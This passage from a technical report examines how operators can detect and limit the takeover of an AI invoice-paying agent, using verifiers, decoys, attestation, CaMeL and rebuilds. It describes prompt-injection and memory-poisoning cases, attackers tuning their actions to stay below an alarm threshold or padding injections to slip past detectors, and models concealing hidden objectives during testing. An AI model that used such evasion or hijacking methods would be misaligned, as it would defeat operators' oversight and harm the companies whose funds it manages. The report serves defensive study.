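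Test sets also contain a far higher share of attacks than an operator is likely to see. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of agent detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, the monitor that compares actions with the user's request, on AgentDojo. Its AUC was about 93% with either of two language models. At a 2% attack rate, though, only about 10% of its alarms would be real with Llama 3.3, and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

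Four measurements give an operator more to work with.

The tester should report the whole distribution of detection delays, for instance the median and the slowest tenth, because the average hides the runs in which an attacker stays longest. An alarm before the takeover counts as a false alarm, not a detection.

The tester measures the **false-alarm interval** on the honest copies, and this takes a lot of data. If a verifier raises no alarm in $N$ honest actions, the tester can be 95% confident only that the interval is longer than about $N/3$ actions. To support a claim of 100,000 actions for the invoice agent, the tester would need about 300,000 honest actions without an alarm, or 30 copies running for 50 days each.

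Some runs reach the action limit without an alarm, and leaving them out makes the average delay look too short. If a test stops 2,000 actions after each takeover, the average over the detected runs will be below 2,000, even if the true average is 3,300. If false alarms occur once every 100,000 actions on average, about 10% of the honest copies will raise one within 10,000 actions, so a 10% detection rate over that period would be no better than chance.

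**Harm before alarm** is the total damage the compromised agent does before the verifier detects it. Operators usually care about this more than about the detection delay.

### Harm before alarm

Suppose every harmful act by the invoice agent looks unusual, and the 1% of unusual but innocent actions continue as before. If the share of unusual actions rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and the average delay is $N$ actions, then

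$$\text{harmful acts before alarm} \approx N\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

With the detection delays from Lorden's formula, an agent commits about 5 harmful acts before it is detected if its rate of harmful acts rises to 20%, about 17 if the rate rises to 3%, and about 53 if it rises to 1.5%. The smallest increase does the most total damage because the delay grows faster than the rate of harm falls.

The table adds the results for CUSUMs with a false-alarm interval of about 100,000 actions, each set for one size of attack.

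| Verifier | Rise to 20% | Rise to 3% | Rise to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious threshold, set for the actual attack | 5 | 17 | 53 |
| CUSUM set for 20% | 4 | 34 | 110 |
| CUSUM set for 3% | 7 | 9 | 30 |
| CUSUM set for 1.5% | 11 | 12 | 17 |

A tester who tried only the blatant attack would choose the CUSUM set for 20%, which allows the fewest harmful acts in that column. But a patient attacker could commit 110 harmful acts before it raised an alarm. The CUSUM set for 1.5% allows seven more acts than the 20% one against the blatant attacker, but at most 17 in any of these three cases. An attacker who knows the setting could choose a still smaller rise. Even with a CUSUM designed for the attack, the worst case under the small-change approximations is about 24 harmful acts, from a rise to 1.1% that lasts almost four months.

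Slow attacks leave more time for other ways of exposing them. At a rise to 1.5%, with the cautious threshold, the attacker commits about one harmful act a day for 53 days, and an unpaid supplier might well complain before those 53 days are up. The blatant attacker commits its five acts in about three hours, which is too little time for a complaint to help.

Counting acts also treats them as equally harmful. At the average payment of \$500, 53 diverted payments cost \$26,500, less than a single diverted bill of \$30,000. A test should therefore add up the money lost or records exposed, and state the largest loss that a single act could cause.

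The test should also count an attack as harmful only if it changes the outcome of the task. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on teams of agents and recorded this separately from whether the attack worked at its point of entry. Attacks often succeeded at entry in 90% or more of cases, but the share of those successes that led to harm ranged from 7.1% to 100%. An email that misleads the invoice agent, for example, should count as harm only if the agent then pays the wrong account.

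### An attacker who knows the threshold

The attacks above have a fixed size, but a capable attacker adjusts to the alarm. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, built a test around such an attacker, who knows the detector's model and threshold and always stays just below it. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold, so the usual curve of detections against false alarms is useless. They plotted two other quantities instead:

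- the most damage an undetected attack can do per unit of time;
- the average time between false alarms.

Of two detectors with the same time between false alarms, the better one allows less damage.

This measure explains why accumulating evidence helps even against an attacker whom it never catches. Let $r_k$ be the gap between the predicted and the observed value at step $k$. A detector that looks at one step at a time allows a gap of up to its threshold $\tau$ at every step, or $n\tau$ in total after $n$ steps. The CUSUM in the paper keeps the score

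$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\ S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when the score passes its own threshold $\tau'$. The attacker can use up that threshold once, and after that can add only $\delta$ at each step, so the total is $\tau' + n\delta$.

For the invoice agent's daily payments, a frozen alarm at three standard deviations lets an attacker take \$180,000 in 30 days. A CUSUM that counts only excess payments, with $\delta$ at \$1,000 and $\tau'$ at \$10,000, lets the attacker take \$11,000 on the first day and \$1,000 a day after that. The total is \$40,000 in 30 days if honest payments stay at their average. If honest totals follow a bell curve, the CUSUM would also raise fewer false alarms, about one every 940 days compared with one every 740.

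Urbina and colleagues compared detectors in three settings.

| Setting | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Room-sized water treatment plant | False readings of acidity and of a tank's water level | CUSUM could prevent the tank from overflowing, with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The one-step test could do so only with a very low threshold and many false alarms |
| Recorded traffic from a US water utility with over 100 controllers | False measurements over ten minutes | CUSUM allowed smaller deviations, and modelling related signals together reduced them further |
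| Simulated power grid | Tampering with equipment that regulates frequency | CUSUM did better except when false alarms were only seconds apart, and a better physical model cut the deviation about tenfold |

The acidity experiment shows that testing only with convenient attacks can make a check look more effective than it is. A linear model of the plant with a CUSUM had caught every simple attack. But even with a more detailed linear model, attacks designed to stay below the detection threshold took less than three minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage equipment. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes but couldn't prevent it.

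The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot detect an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators, because that attacker can report exactly what the model predicts while driving the plant to any state. Similarly, a diverted payment leaves call names and daily totals unchanged.

Agent detectors have a comparable weakness. Several of the detectors Abbasi and colleagues trained relied on the length of tool results, which an attacker can choose. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected text cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77% to 3%. The researchers didn't check whether the longer injections still fooled the agent, but a tester can check this as well as whether the detector catches them.

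Urbina and colleagues also advise measuring false alarms on data from a system in use, which gives the most reliable figures, and testing attacks in simulation, which allows the widest range because nothing can break. For the invoice agent, this means running the verifier silently on the live log to count false alarms, and attacking only sandboxed copies.

### What current benchmarks cover

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and compared ten benchmarks. The benchmarks covered only attacks within a single session, and none tested slow drift, dormant triggers or attacks that build up across sessions. Claims that a defence handles slow attacks therefore could not be checked against a common test.

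The finding needs some qualification because Chu classified all the papers alone, and no second person checked the categories. The survey also describes a benchmark for backdoors hidden in language models. It counts this benchmark as work on dormant threats but leaves it out of the ten, so the gap is in tests of whole agents.

Newer work has begun to fill the part of the gap that concerns memory:

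- *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) introduces MPBench, which measures separately whether an attack gets into an agent's memory and whether the agent retrieves it in a later session.
- *MemSecBench* (2026) follows a malicious memory from the moment the agent stores it to an external consequence and then to its repair. One of its examples is the routine approval of a new vendor. All the tested combinations of agent software and language model were vulnerable.
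- *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests poisoning through memory, using sandboxed tasks and synthetic histories.
- *MemHarmBench* (2026) covers prompt injection that carries over from one session to another.

Chu's statement about attacks across sessions is therefore out of date. But MPBench and *MemSecBench* test whether an attack on the agent works, whereas an operator needs to know how soon a verifier detects it. To measure that, the operator would have to add a long honest record and a verifier. Chu's advice to leave at least five session changes between planting an attack and using it is a sensible minimum for such a test. For the invoice agent, a gap of 30 days would be more realistic.

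AgentDrift comes closer to measuring delay, because its labels mark where each injection occurs and which steps the attacker controls. However, its runs average fewer than six steps (71,024 labelled steps in 12,536 runs), so no agent builds up a reputation before an injection.

*Agent-Canary-Mas*, the test of agent teams, deliberately leaves out most late takeovers. Its attacker is a legitimate participant who misuses only the messages and descriptions that its role normally allows it to publish. Liu and colleagues exclude stolen credentials, compromised computers, changes to another agent's instructions or tools, and attacks on the software supply chain. These exclusions would rule out Drift, Context.ai and SolarWinds.

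In the benchmark, a task counts as "long-horizon" if an early message still matters at a later stage of the same task. Each run starts from a separate state, which allows a clean comparison between the honest and malicious versions but removes any earlier record. The matched pairs would still be a good starting point for the procedure above if a tester gave both members of a pair the same months of history.

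### What no behavioural test can establish

Some researchers doubt that behavioural tests can support strong safety claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) raises this doubt about laws and policies that require developers to show that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so passing any number of tests can't prove that a model has no hidden objective.

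They limit this to claims that something dangerous and hidden is absent. They accept behavioural tests as enough evidence that a capability is present or that bias stays within stated bounds.

Seth and Sankarapu respond to the objection that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and arguments about probability. They answer that aircraft and medical devices have better-understood failures and operate within limits set by physics or chemistry, while advanced AI has no comparable limits yet. They would change their minds if evaluators began to catch hidden objectives routinely without looking inside the model.

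Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside testers usually lack the access this requires. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

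The argument applies fully to an invoice agent with a dormant trigger, because testing it without the trigger only adds to its clean record.

An agent that is honest until someone takes it over on day 51 is a different case. It has no hidden objective on day 50, so a test that finds none that day is correct, but the result stops applying after the takeover. Even a perfect inspection of the model's internals on day 50 would find nothing wrong. Inspecting the model file after the takeover wouldn't help either, because a hostile email or a stolen key doesn't change the file. A probe that ran during every task might catch the email's effect, but the operator of a commercial model usually can't install one.

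After the takeover, a behavioural check cannot distinguish the compromised agent from an honest one as long as the attacker makes it do what an honest agent would have done. During that time, the absence of an alert does not prove that the agent is sound. Once the attacker does something that the verifier records differently, such as paying a new account, the agent's record no longer matches the one an honest agent would have produced, and the check could detect the difference.

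The midway test supports a claim of the narrower kind that Seth and Sankarapu accept. If the verifier catches all 60 independent takeovers by hostile email within 2,000 actions, the operator can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 95% of similar takeovers that quickly. The result doesn't cover kinds of attack that the tester left out, and the operator can't use it to determine whether the live agent is compromised today.

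## Limiting harm with safeguards that do not rely on history

A behavioural check can miss a takeover or detect it too late, so an operator also needs safeguards that do not depend on how long the agent's record is. Controls on single actions come first because they can stop a harmful act before it happens.

### Authorising each action

The simplest control is to give the agent only the permissions its job requires. The invoice agent, for example, doesn't need to open payroll or edit the supplier file. Anyone who takes over the agent or steals its key then gets only the permissions the agent had.

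The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, describes an attack that exploits a procurement agent's access. An organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when deploying it. An attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alarm because the activity appears in the logs as the work of a trusted agent. The guidance warns that a permission check made only at start-up can become outdated, so the system should check permissions on each call.

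Narrow permissions don't stop misuse of the permissions that the job requires. An approval that covers a single payment can limit this misuse. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in 2025, uses signed digital approvals, called mandates, that an agent presents when it pays. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* that the protocol requires a valid signature and an expiry time but doesn't require anyone to refuse a mandate that an agent has already used. Agents often retry failed calls, so an agent might pay twice with one mandate. An attacker who finds a mandate in a log might also use it elsewhere.

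The researchers, who work at eBay, put a verifier between the agent and the payment service:

1. It checks the signature and rejects a mandate that is older than a set limit, such as 60 seconds.
2. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from the details of the actual request,

$$H = \text{SHA256}(\text{task} \,\|\, \text{agent} \,\|\, \text{merchant} \,\|\, \text{scope}),$$

and compares it with the hash inside the signed mandate.

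3. It looks up the mandate's one-time number in a register. If the number is already there, it rejects the payment. Otherwise it records the number and lets the payment through.

In a simulation, a verifier that made only the protocol's standard checks stopped none of the attacks, while the full verifier stopped all of them without rejecting a legitimate payment. The one-time number alone stopped only repeated payments, and the hash alone stopped only redirected ones. The checks took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 payments a second. The perfect score follows from the rules, so the simulation mainly shows that the verifier is fast and needs both checks.

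An operator would have to add the account number and the amount to the hash, because its four fields don't include them unless the scope does. A thief who copied one of the invoice agent's approvals could then at most repeat a payment the company had already approved, and the one-time number would prevent that too.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still manipulate a legitimate agent into obtaining a valid mandate for a malicious payment. If software grants approvals automatically, an attacker who redirects the agent with a hostile email also gets the payment approved. A person could instead approve payments to new accounts after calling the supplier on a number already on file. Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that a recorded approval doesn't prove that the approver understood the consequences.

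### Keeping untrusted text out of decisions

Hostile emails can hijack an agent because the same model reads outside text and decides what to do next. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits these jobs between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. A quarantined model extracts facts from emails and documents but can't call any tools. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.

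For a routine bill, the invoice agent's program would contain the usual five calls. An email telling the agent to send out the supplier list could not add a sixth call, because the planning model never reads the email.

The email can still change a value in a normal program, and diverting a payment takes only a different account number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the models doesn't by itself protect data from this, so CaMeL adds policies that check the labels before a tool runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which a model takes an email address from an untrusted message, and the address keeps its "untrusted" label wherever the program uses it. For the invoice agent, the policy would require the account number to come from the supplier file.

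CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that its protection can fail when agents pass work to each other, even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them and passed the summary to a notification agent. The database contained a hidden instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

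The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. The evaluation used tasks adapted from AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each model. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
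| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 don't prove that it is immune, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. The protection also made the agents less capable. On a separate set of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

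The loss would probably be smaller for an invoice agent, whose steps hardly vary. But this design does not protect against a stolen key, a tool that changes the payment after the call, or edited instructions that the planning model trusts. It stops a false memory only if the system labels memories drawn from outside text as untrusted.

### Attesting what is running

Attestation reveals some of the changes that CaMeL misses. Software computes a hash of the agent's code, model file and instructions, and the machine signs it with a protected key. The operator compares this hash with those of the approved versions. A substituted model or a rewritten instruction file produces a different hash, even if the agent's behaviour looks normal.

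Attestation doesn't detect a hostile email, because the email changes none of the attested files. The agent's memory changes every day for good reasons, so there is no approved hash to compare it with. Attestation also can't show that the approved version is safe. SolarWinds' poisoned updates, for example, carried the company's valid signature. An operator who rents a commercial model usually can't inspect the model file.

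Stolen keys need a different check, because the honest agent's machine passes attestation while the thief works from another one. Brömme suggests measuring how complete a record is with the ratio

$$C = \frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}},$$

where $N_{\text{expected}}$ is the number of events that should be on record and $M$ is the number that are. The expected number must come from an independent source. If the bank lists 42 payments for a day and the invoice agent's signed log contains 40 of them, $C$ is 95% and someone should look into the other two. This daily comparison needs no baseline and could expose a thief's first payment.

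Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, extend attestation from files to behaviour. Their system, AEGIS, protects agents on shared scientific computers. It works as follows:

1. Before a job starts, the operator declares which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may move and what it may share. AEGIS signs this profile and ties it to the job.
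2. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's file accesses, network connections and program launches.
3. Every second, the monitor signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also looks for files that one agent writes and another soon reads, which may be a hidden channel.
5. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, removes its file access, suspends it, or ends it and cancels its credentials.

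The profile comes from the task rather than past conduct, so the check is whether the agent's low-level actions fit the task's purpose. The researchers tested AEGIS against four attacks: poisoned data files, hostile text in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and agents that worked together to smuggle data out. It caught each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. By then, the agents had typically sent out 50 to 519 bytes, enough for a password.

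Li and colleagues also ran simpler defences on recordings of the same attacks. Leak prevention, file auditing and sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks, and analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

These results come from a small test that favoured the system. Switching off any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through, so the attacks closely matched the checks. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, or 14 false alarms a day for the invoice agent. The system also relies on a trustworthy operating system and a well-written profile.

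AEGIS would probably miss the diverted payment, because the profile allows the agent to use its payment tool and contact its bank.

An operator can also test an agent's behaviour directly. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, which sends an agent requests inside, outside and just beyond its declared abilities. One language model grades the answers, and a log shows which tools the agent used. A single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's score to zero. Running such a test nightly might expose rewritten instructions or a changed model. It would miss an attack that starts only when the agent reads a particular bill, and AgentTrust so far tests only single exchanges.

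### Planting decoys

A decoy is a fake resource that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with naming four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The operator of the invoice agent could plant a false bank key in the agent's settings or a fake payroll file in a folder it can access. An alarm triggered by any use of these decoys needs no baseline of past behaviour, so it works as well on the agent's first day as on day 51.

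Decoys are well suited to catching thieves who collect keys in bulk, as in the Drift and Context.ai cases. If a server holds 100 tokens and five are decoys that look real, a thief who tries 20 at random has a 68% chance of using at least one decoy.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested how language-model attackers respond to decoys. The target was a mock records service with a page that leaked a real access key. In the main experiment, a small model attacked each of three versions of the service 20 times.

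| Version of the service | Attacks that took the records | Attackers detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The page leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| The page is gone | 0 | 0 |
| The page shows a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, and the decoy added a way to detect attempts. In an earlier trial, a larger model ignored a decoy backup file and a decoy interface because the real key was within reach. Ghifiardi concludes that decoys must lie on the attacker's path. The invoice agent's attacker may never have to depart from the agent's normal workflow, because diverting a payment requires only the real tool and a real bill.

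Honest agents sometimes use decoys too. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose a decoy key that seemed to have leaked, and the system cut it off. When compromises are rare, even rare mistakes by honest agents can cause a large share of the alarms. If one agent in 1,000 is compromised, and on a given day a compromised agent has a 10% chance of touching a decoy and an honest one has a 0.01% chance, only about half of the alarms are real. A short suspension, such as the 15-minute block in Ghifiardi's system, is therefore a better first response than permanent removal.

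The vendor Tracebit's *How do I verify an AI agent hasn't been hijacked* concedes that a company's approved agents will eventually trip the company's decoys. Tracebit's product steers approved agents away from the decoys and labels their alerts separately. This reduces noise, but an agent compromised after a legitimate history is still an approved agent, so an operator who ignores alerts from approved agents would discard the ones that could reveal the takeover.

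The placement of decoy credentials can reduce both problems. The design in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) keeps real credentials in the software that runs the tools and puts only decoys in the text that the model reads. An honest invoice agent never needs to write out a key, so a decoy key in one of its emails is strong evidence of an attack. The prototype doesn't cover keys hidden in the arguments of tool calls. Attackers may also learn to spot decoys, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work on attack agents that skip machines they suspect are traps.

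### Rebuilding from a clean state

An operator can also remove a compromise that nobody has noticed. In 1991, Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung showed that a network can compute securely even if an attacker moves from machine to machine and eventually reaches all of them. The network must keep restoring its machines, and the attacker must never control too many at once. In 2002, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov turned the idea into a practical system that runs several copies of a service and regularly restarts each one from a clean state with new keys, whether or not anyone suspects a compromise. The service tolerates any number of compromises over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the copies are compromised in any short period.

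The regular restarts help even with a single invoice agent, which has no honest copies to outvote it. At each restart, the operator rebuilds the agent by deleting the running instance, reinstalling approved code and instructions, restoring memory from a checked copy and issuing new keys. The table shows the average number of harmful acts under the cautious alarm threshold, assuming that each takeover happens just after a rebuild and that the next rebuild removes it.

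| Time between rebuilds | Unusual actions rise to 20% | Rise to 3% | Rise to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebuilds | 5 | 17 | 53 |
| 30 days (6,000 actions) | 5 | 17 | 30 |
| 7 days (1,400 actions) | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| 1 day (200 actions) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Rebuilds help most against slow attackers, where the alarm is least effective. They do nothing about blatant attackers, but the alarm catches those within hours.

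The benefit disappears if the compromise survives the rebuild. A false note returns with the restored memory, and a hostile email still in the mailbox can take over the new agent within minutes. The operator should restore only memories with a known source and mark old emails as processed. The verifier should also keep its running CUSUM score through the rebuild. Otherwise each rebuild would reset the score, and evidence of an attacker who returns every day would not accumulate.

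Replacing an agent's keys is as important as replacing its software, because a thief with a copied key doesn't need the old agent. Replacing keys every 90 days would probably have done little to prevent the Drift thefts, which took 11 days. Keys that expire within an hour would limit a thief who had copied them once, but not one who was still inside the server and could copy the new ones.

### Delaying updates and payments

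Waiting to install new versions gives other people time to discover an attack. The malicious version of postmark-mcp was on the registry for about eight days, so a company that waited two weeks would have avoided it. Two weeks would have been too short for XZ Utils, where discovery took five weeks, and for SolarWinds, where it took more than eight months. Waiting also leaves known security holes open for longer. An operator could exempt urgent fixes after someone has reviewed them, although an attacker may label a malicious update as urgent.

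Delay is more useful for irreversible actions. Suppliers often give customers several weeks to pay, so the invoice agent could schedule each payment five days before the bank sends it. The agent takes 1,000 actions in those five days. If an attacker raises the share of unusual actions to 3%, the alarm comes after 875 actions on average, before the bank has sent any of the 17 fraudulent payments, though some runs will take longer. If the share rises to only 1.5%, the alarm takes about 53 days, and the bank would send roughly 48 of the 53 fraudulent payments before then.

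The delay works only if the agent can't shorten it and someone cancels the waiting payments when the alarm goes off. The delay also allows time for other warnings, such as an employee reporting an unfamiliar account in the payment queue.

### Revoking access along a delegation chain

If a compromised agent has passed work to others, the operator has to cut off more than that one agent after an alarm. Suppose an inbox agent reads the company's mail and forwards bills to the invoice agent, which asks a payment agent to pay them. If an attacker uses a hostile email to take over the inbox agent, the payment agent may be acting on corrupt requests even though its own key and software remain sound.

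*Agent-ZTA* sets out rules for this situation. It separates the authority that an agent received from the authority it can use now:

$$E = D \cap C \cap K.$$

An action goes ahead only if it is in all three of the sets $D$, $C$ and $K$. $D$ contains the actions that the delegation allows. $C$ contains the actions that the affected branch of the workflow may still perform, and it shrinks if the operator puts the branch in a restricted mode. $K$ contains the actions that the policy permits, given the reported condition of the agent and of the agents above it.

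After an alarm about the inbox agent, the payment agent might keep its permission to read balances but lose its permission to pay. An unrelated agent that writes monthly reports could keep working. Warnings also travel upwards, so an alarm about the payment agent can lead the system to reassess the task that the invoice agent gave it. If required information about an agent's condition is missing or out of date, the system denies the request.

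The paper gives worked examples but no measurements. Its model relies on another system to detect the compromise and can't reverse a completed payment. Cutting access can be very quick once there is an alarm. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a decoy alarm blocked an attacker with a valid key within 303 milliseconds, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. That delay is negligible compared with the days a behavioural alarm may take.

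Delegations that expire automatically end even if nothing has raised an alarm. If the inbox agent's right to forward bills lasts one day, and the system checks the agent's condition before renewing it, the system has at least one chance a day to catch an undetected problem.

### Sizing limits by the detection delay

With a limit on each payment, the maximum loss before an alarm is that limit multiplied by the number of harmful payments. The table shows the result for different limits, using the average number of harmful payments, again under the cautious alarm threshold.

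| Limit per payment | 5 payments (rise to 20%) | 17 payments (rise to 3%) | 53 payments (rise to 1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$500 | \$2,500 | \$8,500 | \$26,500 |
| \$2,500 | \$12,500 | \$42,500 | \$132,500 |
| \$20,000 | \$100,000 | \$340,000 | \$1,060,000 |

An operator can also calculate the limit from the loss it can bear. A company that can bear a loss of \$50,000 and expects 17 harmful payments should set the limit at about \$2,900. If it also wants to cover the slow attacker's 53 payments, the limit falls to about \$940. These figures use average delays, so a careful operator would set the limit lower.

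The invoice agent's average payment is \$500, so a general limit of \$500 would send many ordinary bills to a person for review. A better rule would apply the limit only to accounts the company hasn't paid before, because diverted payments go to these accounts and most legitimate payments don't.

A daily cap protects against a different attack, in which someone adds many fraudulent payments to the honest ones. Honest payments come to about \$20,000 a day. With a cap of \$30,000, the attacker can add about \$10,000 a day, or a total of about \$44,000 before the alarm for a rise to 3% goes off.

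### What official guidance recommends

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May on behalf of agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Its other recommendations include:

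- a separate identity and separate keys for each agent;
- human approval for high-stakes actions, in addition to agreement among several agents;
- a ban on agents changing their own permissions;
- delegations with an expiry time and a record of who granted them;
- automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly;
- a way to return to an earlier version that is known to be good;
- logs that the agents can't alter.

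In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to keep permissions to a minimum, require human approval for high-impact actions and monitor agents continuously. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* adds kill switches and secure decommissioning, so that old agents don't keep their access.

The guidance doesn't measure how much each practice helps, and an operator has to decide which to adopt first. Taken literally, the guidance would rule out an invoice agent that sends money by itself. The agent could still prepare the payments, and an employee could release the day's 40 payments in one batch. That employee would need to see which accounts are new, because someone looking at a long list of familiar names is more likely to approve it without reading it.

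### What behavioural checks still add

The joint guidance recommends monitoring but warns that if someone acts under a trusted agent's identity, detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss this until a clear anomaly appears. Behavioural checks are still worth having, because none of the other safeguards prevents everything that these checks could detect.

| Route of compromise | Most useful safeguards | What a behavioural check may still catch |
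|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Single-use approvals, short-lived keys, comparison with the bank's records | Unusual requests in the outside service's log |
| Injected instructions | Separation of untrusted text, payment only to accounts on file | Extra lookups before a correct payment |
| Poisoned memory | Untrusted labels, restoring memory from a checked copy | A gradual change in how the agent handles bills |
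| Changed tool | Attestation of local tools, delayed updates | Bad outcomes, such as complaints from unpaid suppliers |
| Changed model | Attestation, if the operator runs the model | A new way of dividing up the same job |
| Changed configuration | Attestation against the approved version | Tasks that the agent has never done before |

The check is most useful against misuse that the rules permit. For example, an attacker could make the invoice agent study ten old bills before each payment. This breaks no rule and may not touch any decoy, but the extra lookups change the agent's pattern of work.

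Several other safeguards also need an alarm. Someone has to decide when to cancel pending payments, revoke a delegation or return to an earlier version, and a behavioural alarm can prompt that decision. The log can then help the operator work out when the compromise happened, and so which copy of the agent's memory to restore and which payments to ask the bank about.
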